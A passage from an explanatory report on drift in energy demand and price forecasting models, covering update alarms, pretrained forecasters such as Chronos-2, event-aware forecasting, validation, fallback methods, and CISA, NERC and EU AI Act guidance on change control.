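The last row is the most informative for an operator. AdaptLSTM raised no alarm on the unaltered container data, which Miao and colleagues interpret as appropriate for stable conditions. Yet updating the model at every step more than halved the error. The alarm compares current errors with earlier ones, so it can detect when a model has become less accurate, but not whether an update would improve it.

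The savings were also small. Miao and colleagues project that selective updating would cut the annual computing bill of a company with 10,000 machines from $1,165 to $412. A grid operator has far more at stake in a bad forecast, and its main expense from frequent updates is more likely to be the staff time needed to check them.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Large pretrained models offer a way to avoid retraining. Their developers train them once on a very large collection of data, most or all of it unrelated to the user's system. With each request, the user supplies recent measurements, including the latest, as context, and the model forecasts what comes next without changing its internal settings.

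Spoek and colleagues tested two such models: Chronos-2, trained on real and artificial time series, and TabPFN-TS, trained only on artificial tables of data. On the Munich network in 2024, Chronos-2 had an error of 12.5% and TabPFN-TS 13.1%, compared with 14.6% for the best model trained on that network's 2023 data. On the much larger Flensburg network, the corresponding errors were 9.8%, 10.4% and 10.7%, and the gap between the pretrained models and the best locally trained ones could have been due to chance. Flensburg's heat demand had changed less since 2023, so the pretrained models probably had less drift to overcome.

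In the four-year comparison in Munich, supplying recent data also seems to have had much the same effect as retraining. From 2021 to 2024, Chronos-2's average lead over the models that were never retrained grew from 5.4 to 8.2 percentage points, while its lead over the retrained ones stayed between 3.7 and 4.5 points.

Someone still has to decide how much context to supply. For hourly forecasts, 12 weeks gave the lowest error, and a full year was no better. Replacing half of the 12 weeks with data from the same season of the previous year raised TabPFN-TS's error from 11.7% to 12.7%, perhaps because the network had grown since then.

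On 1 December, a 12-week context goes back only to early September. If the first severe cold arrives the next day, the context contains no example of how these customers respond to it, and the model must rely on patterns from its original training. This is still extrapolation, even if the training data included cold weather in other systems. In both networks, high heat loads also exceeded the upper end of Chronos-2's predicted range too often, so an operator who used that range to set its reserve would hold too little reserve.

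The errors would be somewhat larger in practice, because the main tests used actual temperatures. With archived weather forecasts for the second half of 2024, Chronos-2's error rose by 10.1% and TabPFN-TS's by 7.4%.

The results for electricity demand are more mixed. In *ElecLoad*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, with LightGBM, a decision-tree method trained for the task, and with their own system. The table shows total absolute error as a percentage of total demand. SPP is a grid operator in the central United States, Nord is a set of national demand records, and GEFCom2014 comes from a forecasting competition.

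| Test | LightGBM | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 | ElecLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, one day | 4.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| SPP, one day | 4.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Texas, one day | 7.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Nord, four days | 5.9% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| GEFCom2014, four days | 9.0% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Australia, four days | 15.6% | 14.0% | 14.8% | 13.5% |

The pretrained models were clearly better than LightGBM at forecasting one day ahead, but worse in two of the four-day tests. LightGBM may be a weak stand-in for an operator's own model, since the study's training data contain only 320 one-day cases from PJM. PJM's own day-ahead error averaged 1.63% in June 2026, about half the pretrained models' error. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and possibly different areas, but PJM has little reason, based on it, to replace its models with an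 unadapted pretrained one.

### Forecasts that use notices of events

Zhang and colleagues' system, ElecLoad, uses a language model to try to anticipate changes in electricity demand. The model receives past demand, numerical inputs such as weather, and text such as weather alerts, event schedules and notices from grid operators. It estimates when each event will affect demand and whether effects overlap, as when England played a World Cup match during a heatwave in June 2026 and viewers watched with electric fans running. It then either forecasts the whole period at once or divides it into up to four parts, forecasts each one, and revises any forecasts that seem inconsistent with the events.

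ElecLoad had the lowest error in 13 of 22 comparisons with 14 other methods. It ranked second to fourth on the grids in Texas and Australia, which the researchers had excluded from its training data.

The benefit of the notices themselves is harder to judge. On PJM days with several relevant events, adding the text reduced ElecLoad's error from 4.6% to 3.7%. On days with no events, it raised the error slightly, from 2.4% to 2.6%. But the text also reduced the error from 3.8% to 3.3% when every notice was irrelevant to PJM's demand. Knowledge of events cannot explain that improvement, so some of the gain on days with relevant events may also come from something else.

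Many of the GEFCom2014 cases use invented events. The researchers changed the demand record to match each event's specified effect and gave the system a description of the event. This tests whether the system can work out an effect from a description, but the real effect of an event is often unknown. In March 2020, for example, a notice of the French lockdown would have given the date of the change but not how far demand would fall.

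Event notices could help with drift caused by a change on an announced date, such as the connection of a large data centre. Gradual changes, such as households buying heat pumps, come without notices, so operators still have to detect them from measurements or a register.

### Testing a new version before release

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, as the mobile network and Munich studies both found. *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction* (Salihoglu, Ahmed and Asadi, 2025) describes a model of California's day-ahead electricity prices that keeps an update only if it improves forecasts on a separate validation set. Compared with a model trained once, this reduced the mean squared error by about 23% and the mean absolute error by 3.4%. The larger fall in squared error suggests that most of the gain came from the hours with the largest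 errors.

Whether an updated model passes validation depends on which data the validation set contains. If all the data predate a change in the system, the test may reject an update that describes the new system. It may also approve a model that no longer forecasts winter conditions accurately if the data cover only the last few weeks.

Scoring a new model on past extremes can mislead. A model that correctly describes today's heat pumps should overestimate demand on a cold day before they were installed, by 1,200 MW at −5°C in the earlier example. An operator who approved only models that reproduced the old demand would reject the correct one. Engineers can instead run the new model on that day's weather and check whether its forecast exceeds the old demand by roughly what the added heat pumps would use.

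After these tests, the operator can run the new model beside the old one while acting only on the old one's forecasts. This quickly exposes software faults and absurd results, but small improvements take much longer to confirm. Suppose the new model's average daily error is 50 MW smaller, and the daily difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 300 MW. After 30 days, the average difference has a standard error of 55 MW, so chance could easily explain the improvement. If the days are independent, the improvement takes about 144 days to reach two standard errors. An operator facing fast drift cannot wait that long, and has to rely more on replayed data and on knowing why the old model failed.

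Each released version also needs a record of its training data, settings, test results and approval, so that engineers can reproduce a bad forecast and find which change caused it. The operator should keep the previous version ready to use and continue to supply it with current data. A model that relies on last week's demand cannot resume immediately if nobody has stored that week's data in the required format.

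Going back to an earlier version of the model undoes a faulty update but does not correct drift, because the earlier version is also out of date if the system has changed. The operator then needs a different kind of fallback.

### Falling back to a simpler method

A fallback is useful only if it forecasts better than the drifted model. In Munich, the models last trained on 2020 data had an average error of 20.7% in 2024, while repeating the previous day's heat load gave an error of 22.5%. After four years without retraining, the models were barely worth using, but falling back on the previous day's load would still have made the forecast slightly worse.

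The threshold for switching should therefore depend on how well the fallback performs. Suppose a demand model normally has an error of 1.5%, and a simple rule based on last week's demand has an error of 3%. An operator who switched as soon as the model's error passed 2% would replace its forecast with a worse one. Running the simple rule every day, even when nobody uses its forecasts, lets the operator see when the model is no longer more accurate. The operator also needs a stricter condition for switching back, such as two weeks of better forecasts from the model, to avoid switching between the two methods every few days.

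A threshold based on past errors is crossed only after the model has made bad forecasts. For a record cold day, the operator needs a threshold based on inputs, which can be crossed as soon as the weather forecast shows temperatures outside the training range. The rule that copies last week's demand would be a poor fallback on such a day because it ignores the cold. A simple equation in which demand rises by a physically reasonable amount for each degree of cold might do better, with extra reserve held alongside it. The fallback also should not use the same data feed as the main model, since a fault in that feed would disable both.

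The fallback depends on the system. If a trained model that checks grid security is out of use, the operator can return to conventional simulation, provided it has kept enough computing capacity to run the simulation in time. If a turbine's fault-warning model is out of use, the owner can return to fixed temperature limits and more frequent inspections, though warnings will come later.

People are the last fallback for demand forecasts, but they do not always improve the forecasts, as PJM's experience during Winter Storm Elliott shows. Forecasting by hand also takes practice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. The document recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration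 sensor or voltage reading, and to know what to do if the output is wrong.

A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI describes this risk for grid operators. An operator could reduce it by having staff occasionally write down their own forecast before they see the model's. This would also keep staff in practice at forecasting and provide an independent record of when the model began to go wrong.

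### Guidance from authorities

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote its guidance on AI in operational technology with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies list drift among the main risks and warn that it can reduce safety and equipment availability. They describe it as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, and add that changes to production processes can affect performance. Their description therefore covers both extrapolation and concept drift.

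The agencies advise operators to:

- log the inputs and outputs of AI components, so that engineers can trace decisions later
- define safe operating bounds and a known good state that they can restore
- test new systems on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, before any test in production
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when performance or safety is inadequate
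- include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in their existing safety and emergency procedures

Authorities also advise buyers to negotiate with vendors so that the operator controls when AI features can be switched off. An operator cannot fall back to a simpler method if the vendor has built the model permanently into the equipment.

The guidance does not give numerical thresholds, and its examples deal poorly with drift. In one, a statistical test looks for outliers in the predictions of a model that forecasts when equipment will need maintenance. A model that no longer detects a failing generator may still produce ordinary predictions, which the test would pass. Another example, a fictional plan for the same kind of model, lists premature replacement of equipment as the risk if the AI performs badly, but does not mention missed failures, which were the harder error to notice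 in the wind turbines.

None of this is compulsory. CISA states that the document imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary.

NERC's white paper is also guidance rather than an enforceable standard. It recommends a warning when a model's inputs leave the range of its training data, which would have been useful before Elliott. It also notes that confidence intervals assume new data resemble the old. Prediction intervals have the same weakness under drift. NERC's enforceable rules on comparing models with measurements, described earlier, apply to engineering simulations, not demand forecasts.

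The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but it may not cover demand forecasts. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, among other uses. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider must also collect and analyse data on its performance after sale, which would include evidence of drift. These duties were to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

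Whether a forecast counts as a safety component depends on which part of the Act one emphasises. The definition adopted in 2024 includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a forecast that is thousands of megawatts too low could contribute to that. But the Act's introductory text describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or the people around it and are not necessary for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls. A day-ahead demand forecast is part of normal operation and does not directly protect anyone, so on this reading it is probably outside the high-risk category. A model that warns of dangerous equipment failures is more likely to be included.

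### Frequent updates and change control

Operators of critical equipment normally review and approve each change before it takes effect, and certification usually applies to a specific version. Frequently updated models fit badly into this system. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* says NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updating AI in mind, and asks who should approve such models and how utilities should track updates. It is a company blog post, so it is weak evidence of regulators' views.

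Model updates are harder to review when they are more frequent. The Munich detector signalled the need for a new model about every ten days, and a small team could review each one, at least briefly. In one of its tests, AdaptLSTM made about 60 updates in roughly five hours, too fast for anyone to examine each one before it took effect.

CISA and its partners recommend that operators control changes carefully and continually refine models with new data. Operators can do both if each refinement first passes tests outside production, but the agencies do not discuss what to do when a system changes faster than the tests can run. They distinguish between AI that only makes recommendations, which operators can feed into an existing approval process, and AI that directly influences equipment, where a problem can grow before anyone notices. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety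 standards of industrial environments, and that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology.

Freezing a model does not avoid the problem, because a certified model can become unsafe even if its software never changes. Certifying a fixed version of a pretrained model also has limited meaning. Chronos-2's settings never changed during the Munich tests, so a conventional change log would have been empty, but its forecasts depended on a context that changed every day.

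A practical compromise is to approve the updating procedure and its limits in advance, and require a person to approve any update beyond those limits. The AI Act allows something similar. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, it does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the original one.

Limits on automatic updates can also block necessary corrections. Suppose an operator allows these updates to move a demand forecast by at most 3%. This would contain the damage from a faulty meter, but also block most of the correction after a sudden 10% fall in demand, like the one in the Kalman filter example. Someone on duty therefore needs the authority to lift the limit within hours, and enough evidence to tell whether demand has really fallen, as in a lockdown, or a data feed has broken.
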